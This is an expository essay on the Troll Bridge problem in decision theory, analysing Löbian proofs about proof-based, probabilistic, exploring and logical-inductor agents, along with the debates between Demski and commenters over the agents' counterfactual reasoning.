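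Lines 5 to 7 fill the gap by showing that PA would also prove that the agent crosses. A commenter on the post who got stuck at the same point later found a similar argument, which starts from □¬cross. If PA proves that the agent doesn't cross, it proves every conditional that begins with "cross", including cross → U = 10. The agent crosses when PA proves that conditional, and PA can verify this from the agent's code. So PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't.

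The commenter's argument also shows that the agent has an implicit chicken rule. Its code never mentions proofs of ¬cross, but such a proof would make it cross. This rules out the kind of spurious proof that misled the agents in the five-and-ten problem, but it can also make the agent cross for a bad reason, which the troll punishes.

### Löb's theorem and the order of the assumptions

The original proof has another gap. It makes the same two assumptions in the opposite order:

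1. Suppose the agent crosses.
2. Suppose also that PA proves cross → U = −10.
3. Then PA is inconsistent, so U = −10.
4. Discharge the second assumption: if PA proves cross → U = −10, then cross → U = −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, cross → U = −10.
6. The agent crosses, so U = −10.
7. Discharge the first assumption: cross → U = −10.

Line 5 of the proof uses Löb's theorem while the assumption that the agent crosses is still in force. This is the same mistake as in the puzzle about 2 = 1. A commenter named Stuart pointed it out and asked whether it could be fixed.

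Here the conclusion is correct, and swapping the order of the assumptions repairs the proof. In the eleven-line derivation, the agent's crossing is the inner assumption, so line 10 discharges it first. By line 11 no assumptions are left, and Löb's theorem applies to the whole conditional. Stuart's own suggestion, to let □ refer to proofs that may use the assumption as an extra axiom, has the same effect.

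For the simplest agent, the original order is also safe. This agent crosses only if a certain proof exists, so "cross" is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence. PA therefore proves cross → □cross, which allows Löb's theorem to be used under the assumption "cross". But the original proof doesn't mention this implication, and the repaired proof doesn't need it to justify using Löb's theorem.

A shorter proof sketch in Casper's *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) has the assumptions in the right order. It first supposes that the agent has proved that crossing would blow up the bridge, and then supposes that the agent crosses. Like the original, it concludes directly from there that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

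### Does the agent have to trust its own logic?

Casper later retold the problem for beginners in *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), with a robot called Rob as the agent. His first version included the phrase "assuming the consistency of his logical system". A reader objected that Rob cannot assume this, because by Gödel's second theorem his system does not prove it, so Rob could never complete the argument. Casper agreed the sketch was faulty and rewrote it. The same reader replied that the new version seemed to assume soundness instead (that whatever Rob proves is true). Another reader argued that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P is inconsistent.

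That last claim is correct, by Löb's theorem, but the derivation needs neither assumption. No line uses Con(PA), and line 8 derives its negation from the two suppositions. Line 11 does state that if a certain sentence is provable, it is true, but only for that one sentence, and only because of how a proof of it would affect when the agent crosses and what the troll does. We need soundness only afterwards, to conclude from outside PA that the agent really stays.

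### A second route to the result

We can check the result by solving for the agent's action directly. If the agent crosses, U = 10 is equivalent to ¬□⊥, by the environment's code. PA therefore proves that cross → U = 10 is equivalent to cross → ¬□⊥, and the agent's code becomes

cross ↔ □(cross → ¬□⊥).

On the right, "cross" occurs only inside a box, so by the fixed-point theorem this equation has exactly one solution up to provable equivalence, namely □⊥. Substituting □⊥ for "cross" on the right-hand side gives □(□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which simplifies to □¬□⊥ because □⊥ → ¬□⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The formula □¬□⊥ means that PA proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is equivalent in PA to □⊥.

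So PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. Ranked worlds give the same answer:

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □(cross → U = 10) | true | false | false | false |
| Agent's action | crosses | stays | stays | stays |
| U | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cross → U = 10 | false | true | true | true |
| cross → U = −10 | true | true | true | true |

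At rank 0, every sentence that begins with □ is true, so the agent crosses. □⊥ is also true there, so the troll blows up the bridge. This makes cross → U = 10 false at rank 0, so □(cross → U = 10) is false at every higher rank, and the agent stays. Ranks above 3 look the same as rank 3.

At all high enough ranks the agent does not cross, so it really does not cross. PA does not prove this, because it is false at rank 0. This statement is also equivalent to Con(PA), so PA could prove it only by proving its own consistency. PA does not prove that the agent crosses either, because that is false from rank 1 on. PA can therefore prove cross → □⊥ and still be consistent.

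The solution also suggests a more intuitive proof. Suppose the agent crosses. Then PA proves that crossing yields 10, and crossing yields 10 only if PA is consistent. PA also proves that the agent crosses, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* gave almost this argument in the first person: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent, and I had better not cross. The commenter thought the agent's reasoning looked sane when written this way.

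### What is odd about the result

In the five-and-ten problem, PA refuted the better action and so proved every utility for it. Here PA does not refute crossing, and the only utility it proves for crossing is −10. The chicken rule was meant to ensure that each action has a single provable utility, as is the case here.

PA proves that the action the agent avoids implies □⊥, as it did for the chicken-rule agent that tested the $5 first. That theorem did no harm in the five-and-ten problem, but the troll makes the payoff depend on whether PA is consistent, so the theorem now determines the agent's choice.

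Demski objects to the agent's reason for staying off the bridge, not to the choice itself. Staying off makes sense, because a proof-based agent can't prove that its own logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But one would expect PA to leave open what happens if the agent crosses, whereas PA proves that crossing leads to the worst outcome. The agent also reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing.

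Stuart questioned whether we know enough about the agent's reasoning to call it crazy, because we know from Löb's theorem only that a proof exists, not what it looks like. Demski replied that this agent uses provable consequences as its counterfactuals, that is, its predictions of what each action would lead to. The prediction itself is therefore the problem, whatever proof it comes from. Barasz and colleagues wrote that for agents defined by what they can prove, the structure of provability "gives us a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning", but in Troll Bridge this framework gives a definite answer that looks wrong.

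Demski compares the agent to a chess player who could move the queen into danger and force checkmate in four moves. The player rejects the move, reasoning that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. Demski thinks the player should have judged the move by its consequences before drawing any conclusion about the skill of someone who makes it.

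A commenter replied that such reasoning can be sensible, since someone whose skill varies from day to day, and whose last few moves were bad, has good reason to avoid plans that require skill. Demski accepted this and narrowed his complaint to circular cases, where the move looks bad only because bad moves will follow it, and bad moves will follow only because it looks bad. He was not sure that the proof-based agent is such a case. The agent cannot know that crossing is safe and takes no action without a proof, so it might be right to conclude that it would cross only if something had gone wrong. He thought the problem was clearer for agents that use probabilities, which can take a calculated risk.

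### Does it depend on the default action?

Stuart also objected that the argument seems to depend on the last line of the agent's code, which gives its default action. If that line returned "cross" instead of "stay", the agent could cross without any proof that crossing is good, so line 3 of the derivation would no longer follow.

With this change, the simplest agent crosses regardless of what PA proves. PA is consistent, so the troll does nothing and the agent gets 10. Because the agent always crosses, its crossing implies nothing about whether PA is consistent, so PA no longer proves that crossing leads to −10.

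Demski replied that if an agent reasons sensibly only with the right default, its designer needs some way to choose that default in advance, and he did not see how this could be possible in general. He also suggested changing the troll so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent reaches its last line. This would remove the objection that the agent reasons as if it controlled PA's consistency, but the agent would still use a circular argument to conclude that crossing leads to an explosion. Demski noted that he had not checked the proof for this variant in detail and that it could be wrong.

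The adapted troll fails to stop the simplest agent from crossing. PA proves cross → U = −10, but the agent has no code that responds to this proof. It crosses anyway, reaching its last line, and the troll blows up the bridge. The prediction is correct and not circular.

Another agent stays off the bridge if PA proves cross → U = −10 and otherwise crosses. It stays even with the original troll, but only because it has the five-and-ten problem. PA proves cross → U = −10 by the same use of Löb's theorem as in that problem. This proof doesn't involve the troll, so the agent would stay even if the bridge were safe.

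The agent in Demski's post is less simple than either of these. In the version that one commenter transcribed, it goes through the possible utilities from highest to lowest and asks, for each one, whether PA proves that an action leads to it:

```
def A():
  if PA proves "A = cross → U = 10": return cross
  if PA proves "A = stay → U = 10":  return stay
  if PA proves "A = cross → U = 0":  return cross
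  if PA proves "A = stay → U = 0":   return stay
  return stay
```

Changing the last line of this program has no effect. PA proves from the environment's code that staying yields 0, so the fourth test always succeeds if the agent reaches it. The original troll is therefore enough to cause the problem, whatever the default action is. Stuart later proposed a general algorithm of this kind to escape the problem. Demski replied that the usual proof still works, because the agent has a proof that staying yields 0 and will cross only if it finds a proof that crossing yields at least 0. Stuart agreed.

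### The order of the tests again

Stuart's general algorithm did not specify which action the agent tests first at each utility. He thought the order made no difference, and Demski sketched a proof meant to cover either order. But the order does matter. In the program above, the agent tests crossing first. The second row of this table shows what happens if it tests staying first:

| First test | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
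|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | crosses, gets −10 | stays, gets 0 | stays, gets 0 |
| Staying | stays, gets 0 | crosses, gets 10 | crosses, gets 10 |

An agent that tests staying first would stay if PA were inconsistent, because PA would then prove everything and the first test would succeed. The agent therefore crosses only if PA is consistent. PA can prove this implication, cross → Con(PA), from the agent's code, and so it also proves cross → U = 10. The agent crosses, and the troll lets it pass.

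Demski's sketch fails for this agent because its conclusion is too strong. It assumes that the agent crosses and that PA proves cross → U = −10, and concludes that PA is inconsistent, □⊥. Those assumptions imply only the weaker statement that PA proves its own inconsistency, □□⊥.

The missing box also shows how to adapt the troll to this agent. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses when □□⊥ is true. If □□⊥ is true, PA is unsound, though it may still be consistent. At rank 0, the agent stays as before. At rank 1, it crosses, but □□⊥ is true there, so it gets −10. This makes cross → U = 10 false at rank 1, so the agent stays from rank 2 on. PA again proves cross → U = −10, and the agent again avoids a bridge that is in fact safe.

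## Why the Troll Bridge proof does not make arithmetic inconsistent

PA proves that if the agent crosses the bridge, PA is inconsistent. A consistent system can prove this conditional. In 2021, a reader commenting on one of Demski's later posts objected that it could not, and that the derivation must contain a mistake.

### The objection

The reader thought that if PA is inconsistent, so is the mathematics built on it, and the agent should stay off the bridge because any reason for crossing could be unsound. If PA is consistent, in the reader's view, the agent cannot prove U = −10 on the assumption that it crosses, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the agent has no reason to be certain of an explosion. The reader suspected that Troll Bridge was not a well-posed problem.

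Demski replied that a consistent system can prove strange things under an assumption. The reader was rejecting the line "suppose PA proves that crossing implies U = −10", but a proof may suppose anything. The reader answered that this line contradicts the earlier supposition that PA is consistent. They added that once a proof reaches "PA is inconsistent", every later step is unreliable.

Ordinary logic does not require a supposition to agree with earlier ones. Demski pointed to the short proof of A → ¬¬A, which supposes A and then ¬A. Such a requirement would make this proof invalid too. Demski thought that even relevance logic, which restricts how proofs use assumptions, allows assumptions that contradict each other. An absurd supposition does not make the logic inconsistent, because discharging it leaves only a conditional with that supposition as its antecedent.

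The derivation also never assumes that PA is consistent. The reader was right that if PA is consistent and the agent crosses, then U = 10, and PA proves this from the environment's code. But PA also proves cross → □⊥, so if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent.

Adding Con(PA) as an axiom would not help the objection. PA + Con(PA) proves that the agent stays, so it proves every conditional that begins with "cross", including both cross → U = 10, which the reader expected, and cross → U = −10.

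### Replacing U = −10 with 1 = 2

The reader then offered a parody of the derivation, to show that the same reasoning would prove an absurdity:

1. Suppose the agent crosses.
2. Suppose also that the agent proves cross → 1 = 2.
3. Such a proof means that PA is inconsistent, so 1 = 2 is "true" within PA.
4. So if the agent proves cross → 1 = 2, then 1 = 2.
5. By Löb's theorem, cross → 1 = 2.

Demski found the mistake by writing the argument in symbols. Line 3 establishes □(1 = 2), the statement that PA proves 1 = 2. It does not establish 1 = 2 itself. Discharging the suppositions therefore gives

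□(cross → 1 = 2) → (cross → □(1 = 2)).

Löb's theorem requires the same sentence on both sides, with a box on the left and none on the right:

□(cross → 1 = 2) → (cross → 1 = 2).

The parody has one provability operator (□) too many. This is easy to miss because "true within PA" could mean either that PA proves 1 = 2 or that 1 = 2.

Demski's summary leaves out how the suppositions lead to □(1 = 2). Since 1 = 2 is false, □(cross → 1 = 2) is the same as □¬cross. As the previous section showed, a proof of ¬cross would make the agent cross, and PA can verify this, so □¬cross leads to □cross and hence to □(1 = 2). Concluding 1 = 2 from □(1 = 2) would require □(1 = 2) → 1 = 2, which is Con(PA), and PA does not prove Con(PA).

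If the parody worked, PA would be inconsistent. PA would prove cross → 1 = 2, and therefore ¬cross. As the previous section showed, PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if □⊥, so ¬cross is provably equivalent to Con(PA). PA would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent.

The parody's conclusion, "if the agent crosses, 1 = 2", is nevertheless a true material conditional because the agent does not cross, but PA can't prove it.

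### What the troll adds

The original derivation also reaches □⊥ under its suppositions, but it can then take another step. By the environment's code, if the agent crosses and □⊥ is true, then U = −10. This is a statement about the payoff and has no box in front of it. The sentence on the right is therefore the same as the one inside the box on the left, as Löb's theorem requires:

□(cross → U = −10) → (cross → U = −10).

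This step would fail on a bridge without a troll, where crossing always gives U = 10. The assumption □(cross → U = −10) would still imply □⊥, because PA would also prove cross → U = 10 from the environment's code. But □⊥ would not affect the payoff, so U = −10 would not follow. PA would prove only the correct payoff, and the agent would cross.

The payoff doesn't have to be bad. If the troll gave the agent 1,000 whenever PA is inconsistent, PA would prove cross → U = 1,000 in the same way. (The simplest agent would still stay, because it looks only for a proof that crossing pays 10.)

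More generally, since PA proves cross ↔ □⊥, it proves cross → B exactly when it proves □⊥ → B. PA proves these implications when B is U = −10, because the troll acts if PA is inconsistent, and when B is □⊥ itself. It does not prove them when B is 1 = 2 or U = 10, because □⊥ → B is then equivalent to Con(PA).

### Five different claims

Part of the confusion comes from treating several similar-sounding claims as the same claim. Let a be the sentence that the agent takes a certain action.

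- **A bad payoff:** PA ⊢ a → U = x, where x is low.
- **Incompatible payoffs:** PA ⊢ a → U = x and PA ⊢ a → U = y, for two different numbers x and y.
- **A conditional inconsistency:** PA ⊢ a → □⊥.
- **A claimed inconsistency:** PA ⊢ □⊥.
- **An actual inconsistency:** PA ⊢ ⊥.

Each claim sounds a little worse than the one before, but only the claim about incompatible payoffs implies the one after it, and it does so trivially.

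A bad payoff does not imply incompatible payoffs. In Troll Bridge, −10 is the only payoff that PA proves for crossing.

If PA proves that a leads to two different payoffs, it also proves ¬a, since U has only one value. PA then proves every conditional that begins with a, including both a → □⊥ and a → ¬□⊥. Deriving a contradiction from a therefore gives no information about whether PA is consistent.

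In Troll Bridge, however, if PA proved incompatible payoffs for crossing, it would also prove that the agent doesn't cross. PA would then be inconsistent, because the agent crosses if PA proves that it won't. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent that searches for φ isn't programmed to take the $10 if PA proves that it won't, so PA can prove this without being inconsistent.

In Troll Bridge, PA proves a → □⊥, where a is the statement that the agent crosses. This does not imply that PA proves □⊥. To derive □⊥ from the conditional, PA would also have to prove a, which is false because the agent does not cross.

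A proof of □⊥ is not a proof of ⊥. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves □⊥ but not ⊥. If we knew that everything PA proves about the existence of proofs is true, we could infer from a PA proof of □⊥ that PA also proves ⊥. PA cannot prove that its claims about the existence of proofs are true, because by Löb's theorem it does not prove □□⊥ → □⊥.

The table shows which claims hold for three actions that an agent does not take. The last column is for the agent that tests the $5 first under the chicken rule.

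| Claim | Troll Bridge: crossing | Five-and-ten, agent that searches for φ: taking the $10 | Five-and-ten, chicken rule: taking the $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad payoff | yes, −10 | yes, 0 | no, only the correct payoff of 5 |
| Incompatible payoffs | no | yes, every number | no |
| PA ⊢ a → □⊥ | yes | yes, trivially | yes |
| PA ⊢ □⊥ | no | no | no |
| PA ⊢ ⊥ | no | no | no |

### The theory PA + cross

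We can also see the difference by adding the untaken action, crossing, to PA as an axiom. By the deduction theorem, PA + cross proves a statement exactly when PA proves that crossing implies it.

PA + cross proves the false statements that the agent crosses, that PA is inconsistent and that U = −10. But PA + cross is consistent, because "cross" is equivalent to □⊥, so PA + cross is the same theory as PA + ¬Con(PA).

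In the five-and-ten problem with the agent that searches for φ, the corresponding theory is PA + (A = 10). PA proves A ≠ 10, so this theory is inconsistent and gives no coherent account of what would happen if the agent took the $10. PA + cross, by contrast, gives a coherent but false account of crossing.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought this account was right. He argued that when a theory neither proves nor refutes a statement, considering what would happen if the statement were true should give the same result as adding it as an axiom. For example, the axiom of choice is independent of ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory, so supposing it in ZF should give ZFC, which is ZF plus that axiom. Similarly, if we suppose that the agent crosses, the only models of PA left are those in which PA proves a contradiction, and the bridge explodes in those models.

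The comparison shows that the agent's prediction is coherent, but coherence is a low standard. PA + Con(PA) is also consistent, and unlike PA + cross, it is true. The agent uses PA + cross only because it is evaluating an action it does not take.

### Does crossing control whether PA is consistent?

Everyone in these discussions can accept the theorem cross → □⊥. The dispute is over whether the agent should use it to decide whether to cross. A physical action cannot change whether some number codes a proof of 1 = 2, yet the agent avoids crossing as if crossing could.

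In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski wrote that whether he counts the problem against proof-based agents depends almost entirely on whether he finds it unreasonable for them to think that their actions control whether PA is consistent. Some defenders of these agents have told him that this thought makes perfect sense, and that Troll Bridge is therefore an unfair test.

One commenter wrote a speech in the agent's defence, which he was not sure he believed but thought no worse than Demski's interpretation. It compares the agent to a rolling ball. If you reasoned in PA and saw the ball both stop and keep rolling in the next moment, you would conclude that PA is inconsistent. You can rule out seeing this only if you trust PA to be consistent, which you cannot prove in PA. According to the speech, the ball therefore controls whether PA is consistent, and so does the agent, because it makes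 PA inconsistent if it does something its source code implies it won't do.

Demski rejected the part about the ball. PA proves ¬(A ∧ ¬A) for every sentence A, so someone reasoning in PA can rule out a ball that both stops and doesn't stop, without knowing that PA is consistent. He thought the commenter was confusing two levels, since an agent that uses PA is sure that the world is consistent and unsure only whether PA is. The commenter asked what the difference could be for someone who has no other system to reason in, but he later distinguished two ways of expressing consistency: the logical law ¬(A ∧ ¬A), which the agent believes, and the statement about code numbers, ¬□⊥, which the agent can't prove and which the troll checks.

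PA + cross supports Demski on this point, since it is consistent even though it proves □⊥ and every instance of ¬(A ∧ ¬A). The speech also wrongly assumes that PA proves the agent won't cross. Only a stronger theory, such as PA + Con(PA), proves that. The actual reason crossing would imply that PA is inconsistent is that the agent crosses only if PA has proved that crossing yields 10.

### The view from outside

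The commenter's better argument was that the agent reasons correctly about the kind of agent it is. Someone who knows its source code can infer that if it crosses, PA is inconsistent. The agent is looking for logical certainty, and it isn't the agent's fault that there is none. An agent that acted only when it was sure of its logic would never act, but it would not be making a mistake.

This inference also works for theories other than PA. Suppose the agent and the troll both use a theory T that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list. The solution in the previous section still applies, so the agent crosses if and only if T is inconsistent. If we ran many copies of the agent with different such theories, the troll would blow up the bridge under every copy that crossed, and every copy that stayed would have a consistent theory.

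Another commenter accepted the inference but denied that the agent should use it. An observer who sees the agent start to cross should conclude that its reasoning is inconsistent and expect an explosion, though in practice the observer would probably first suspect a hardware fault or a wrong copy of the source code. When deciding, the agent should consider only what its action would cause, not what it would reveal about the agent's logic. The consistency of the proof system controls what the agent does, and the agent's action does not control whether the system is consistent.

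Demski agreed and said this was the problem he meant to point out. The agent chooses as if it had control, much as someone who treats a correlation as a cause chooses as if changing one thing would change the other. He did not claim that the agent has opinions about control.

The many copies show why the observer's view differs from the agent's. The observer compares copies with different theories and finds that the ones that cross are those with inconsistent theories. The agent is choosing an action, and its theory is fixed. If that theory is consistent, changing the last step of the agent's program to make it cross would leave the theory consistent, and the bridge would hold.

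PA's theorems about the agent do not show this difference. Suppose the bridge is broken, so that crossing always yields −10. For the simplest agent, PA proves cross → U = −10 and cross ↔ □⊥, just as it does with the troll. But a program that always crosses would get −10 on the broken bridge and 10 on the troll's.

### When is it sane to reason from one's own proofs?

A third commenter thought Demski's complaint would rule out too much. He imagined an agent that jumps off a roof only if it can falsely prove that jumping is wise, and asked whether this agent chooses whether to be insane by choosing whether to jump. He saw no more control over sanity in Troll Bridge than in that case. He also suggested a bridge that is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason, "Suppose I cross. I must have proved that it's safe, so it is safe, and I get 10." This reasoning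 looks acceptable, although it infers something about the bridge from the agent's own proofs.

The reply was that the agent doesn't need this reasoning. "The bridge is safe" is then a Henkin sentence, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem, and the proof doesn't mention what the agent does.

The commenter then proposed a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent decides to cross. Knowing this equivalence is not enough to justify crossing either. If the bridge is unsafe and the agent is not going to cross, the equivalence is true because both sides are false, and staying is still the right choice. Crossing makes sense if the environment's code makes the bridge safe for anyone who decides to cross, but the equivalence is written with the same ↔ in both cases.

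In his own argument against the agent, Demski compares it to a chess player who rejects a winning queen move because only poor players put their queen in danger. He thinks a player working out what a move leads to should almost never rely on the thought "I'm obviously insane". Otherwise the player may avoid a move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it. Asked for a chess game in which this could really happen, he suggested one with the same structure as Troll Bridge, with the opponent as the troll. The opponent can read the player's source code, and defeats a certain strategy only if the player chose it for a dumb reason.

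Demski's rule implies only that the agent should not be certain of the explosion. As he acknowledged, it would not make the proof-based agent cross. He also objects that this certainty is absurd when the agent's only reason for believing in the explosion is that belief itself, and that reasoning this way leads to poor outcomes.

The charge of circularity is weaker for this agent than for the chess player. As Demski put it, the troll punishes dumb crossing, but that alone is no reason to think that crossing is dumb. He asked whether the proof that crossing implies inconsistency already relies on crossing being a bad idea. The Löbian derivation does begin by supposing a proof that crossing leads to −10. But the shorter argument from Gödel's second theorem starts only from the fact that the agent needs a proof to cross. The agent therefore has a reason to associate crossing with inconsistency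 that does not depend on first judging crossing to be bad. The objection that this is an observer's reason, and the wrong kind for someone deciding what to do, still applies.

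## Troll Bridge for agents that use probabilities

A proof-based agent can reasonably stay off a bridge because it cannot prove that crossing is safe. That reason is not enough for an agent that uses probabilities, which can take a calculated risk. If it believes crossing has a 99% chance of yielding a utility of 10 and a 1% chance of yielding −10, the expected utility of crossing is 9.8, compared with 0 for staying.

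A commenter on *Troll Bridge* expected an agent that uses probabilities to cross, and added that surviving would give it useful outside evidence of its own consistency. Demski replied that an uncertain agent still has to accept what it proves. If the Löbian argument works for this agent too, the agent becomes certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, and has no risk left to weigh. He later added a probabilistic version to the post.

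### The probabilistic version

The agent has a probability distribution P that respects logic, meaning that P gives probability 0 to every sentence that PA refutes. (No program can decide which sentences those are, so this agent is idealised too.)

```
def A():
  if P(cross) = 0: return cross
  if P(stay) = 0:  return stay
  return the action with the higher expected utility,
         or stay if they are equal
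```

The expected utility of an action is the average utility given that the agent takes it. This average is undefined for an action with probability 0, because calculating it requires dividing by zero. The first two tests handle this case and are a version of the chicken rule.

The payoffs are the same as before, but the troll no longer checks whether PA is consistent. It blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first test, P(cross) = 0. Let C be the sentence cross → U = −10, and reason in PA:

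1. Suppose □C.
2. Suppose also cross.
3. By the agent's code, it crossed either because P(cross) = 0 or because crossing had the higher expected utility.
4. If PA is inconsistent, it refutes every sentence, so P(cross) = 0.
5. If PA is consistent, line 1 gives probability 0 to "cross and U ≠ −10". An agent that compared expected utilities would then have expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and would have stayed.
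6. So the agent crossed because P(cross) = 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
7. Discharge the second assumption: C.
8. Discharge the first assumption: □C → C.

PA proves C by Löb's theorem, so the agent expects −10 from crossing and stays, unless P(cross) = 0. We can rule out that exception if P gives a positive probability to everything PA does not refute. P(cross) = 0 would then mean that PA proves the agent won't cross, which the chicken rule prevents if PA is sound.

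The agent could have crossed safely for any reason other than the first test, so Demski thinks it takes the wrong action. For the proof-based agent, he objected only to the reasoning.

The details of the agent's code matter less here than in the proof-based version, where an agent that tested staying first got across. If we swap the first two tests, the agent stays if PA is inconsistent, which contradicts line 2, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. Demski also considers an agent that crosses when the two expected utilities are equal. He changes the troll so that it also punishes crossing after a tie, but the original troll is enough, because under the assumption at line 1 the utilities are −10 and 0.

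### Why a tiny loss is enough

Suppose the explosion is worth −0.000001 instead of −10. An agent that weighs risks should then cross unless it thinks the chance of an explosion is above about 99.99999%. But the derivation still works, because line 5 requires only that crossing be worth less than staying. The agent therefore stays, giving up a possible 10 to avoid losing 0.000001.

It does this even if it is almost sure that PA is consistent. Suppose again that P gives a positive probability to everything PA does not refute, and that PA can prove this about P. Then PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA proves that it won't:

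cross ↔ □¬cross.

In the ranked worlds, the solution is true at rank 0 and false everywhere else, so "cross" is again equivalent to □⊥. If P(□⊥) is one in a million, P(cross) is also one in a million, and the agent crosses only in cases where PA is inconsistent. The probability of an explosion given that the agent crosses is therefore 1. Lowering P(□⊥) lowers P(cross) equally, so this conditional probability stays the same.

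This is why Demski considers the probabilistic agent the better test. An agent that can cross as a calculated risk has no prior reason to think crossing is dumb, and even if it suspected this, it should not be certain. In his view, some payoffs that rank the outcomes in the same order should make the risk worth taking.

### The Smoking Lesion

The agent above follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent takes it. A well-known objection to this theory is the Smoking Lesion problem, an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to abstain, since abstaining does not remove the lesion. But smokers get cancer more often, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend abstaining. Causal decision theory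 evaluates an action only by its effects, so it recommends smoking.

Demski compares the two problems point by point:

| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | a lesion | an inconsistent logic |
| Action it leads to | smoking | crossing |
| Harm it causes | cancer | the explosion |
| Agent's reason to refuse | smokers get cancer more often | a Löbian proof that crossing leads to the explosion |

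The proof-based agent adds an action to its axioms and looks at what follows. Like the agent that uses probabilities, it treats an action it is considering as if it had observed it.

Demski is not satisfied with the usual Smoking Lesion problem and has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". Defenders of evidential decision theory often respond to the usual problem by arguing that a smoker can already feel the urge to smoke, and that given the urge, smoking is no further evidence of a lesion, so the theory allows it. This argument fails in Troll Bridge because the agent gives C probability 1, and learning anything else it considers possible leaves that probability at 1. Demski says he has defended evidential decision theory against similar objections elsewhere, but that his defences do not work here.

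### From the chicken rule to exploration

If the agent simply crossed, it would see that the bridge holds. An obvious remedy is to make it learn from experience and sometimes act at random, which is called exploration. But the troll punishes crossing for a dumb reason, and a random choice is not a good reason to cross. Demski also argues that exploration is closely related to the chicken rule, through four rules that each resemble the next:

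- Take an action if PA proves that you won't take it.
- Take an action if its probability is 0.
- Take an action if its probability is below some small number ε.
- Take an action at random with probability ε.

The first two rules are the same if P gives probability 0 to exactly the sentences that PA refutes. The third extends the second to actions the agent hardly ever takes, whose expected utilities are probably unreliable because the agent has little experience of them. The last rule replaces the agent's own probabilities with an external source of randomness. The chicken rule keeps each action consistent with what the agent can prove, and exploration ensures that the agent has some experience of each action.

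Demski's exploring agent faces the bridge repeatedly. In each round, it explores with a small probability, flipping a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the program above, except that it breaks ties at random. His troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. The proof also needs the bridge to blow up whenever the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0, so we assume that the troll does this too, as before.

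The derivation then needs only one more case. Suppose PA proves that crossing in a certain round yields −10, and that the agent crosses in that round. Its reason for crossing was not a higher expected utility, so either it was exploring or P(cross) = 0. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses only when it explores.

Exploration can't correct this belief. Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds and crosses in half of those. If it also crossed in all the remaining rounds, its average payoff for crossing would be about 9.9, because only one crossing in 199 would end in an explosion. If it stayed in all the remaining rounds, every crossing would end in an explosion, and the average would be −10. Experience would support either habit once the agent had it, but the Löbian proof leads the agent to stay.

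### Does a logical inductor stop crossing?

The P used so far is consistent with every proof, including proofs that no one has found. A more realistic agent becomes more certain of mathematical facts as it computes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every arithmetical sentence and improves these probabilities over time. It works like a betting market in which simple programs trade shares in sentences. The prices serve as probabilities, and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets.

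*Troll Bridge* claims that an exploring agent with such beliefs may cross for a long time and reliably receive 10, then one day find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. The post omits the proof. Demski had sketched one two years earlier in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), but said he had not checked it in detail.

In the sketch, staying pays 5, crossing pays 10, and crossing while exploring pays 0. The agent chooses a policy for round n using the market's beliefs at an earlier stage f(n), such as the logarithm of n. The argument is as follows:

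1. Suppose that by stage f(n), the theorem prover has proved that crossing in round n pays 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses in round n.
3. If n is large enough, the market's beliefs are nearly consistent with what the prover has proved, so the best policy is to stay.
4. The agent must therefore be exploring, and crossing pays 0.
5. Discharge both assumptions and apply Löb's theorem. For large enough n, crossing pays 0.

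A slower-growing f only delays the result. As long as f keeps growing, the market eventually takes the proof into account.

In the comments, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind FairBot, doubted the argument. He warned that it required great care with "sufficiently large" and Löb's theorem, and suggested considering a trader that starts with 90% of the market's money and tries to get the agent to cross. Demski answered that if a sentence's price jumps to 1 as soon as the prover proves it, a proof that crossing is bad would bankrupt this trader at once. If the price rises quickly but not immediately, he could see how that might block the proof.

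A follow-up post, *Passing Troll Bridge*, finds that the version with jumping prices probably does stop crossing. The standard algorithm also appears to allow this. It limits how much each trader can lose, but buying shares in a proved sentence can't lose money. A trader can therefore wait for a proof that crossing is bad, then buy enough shares to outweigh a rich trader who bets on crossing. The existence of a proof then leads the agent to stay off the bridge, which is the step that Löb's theorem needs.

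The post then limits how many shares each trader can buy, even of a proved sentence. A rich enough trader can keep the estimated value of crossing above the value of staying, whatever the theorem prover finds. The agent would ignore a proof of the explosion, so such a proof no longer implies an explosion, and the Löbian argument fails. With the right initial traders, the agent seems to keep crossing forever, except when it explores.

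This result is also incomplete, and the post describes the solution as "horribly hacky". It assumes that the prover does not report explosions more readily than safe crossings, and it relies on an unproved conjecture that a gambler with bad odds will very probably never catch up with a much richer opponent. The modified algorithm is not strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it, but according to the post it keeps all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved.

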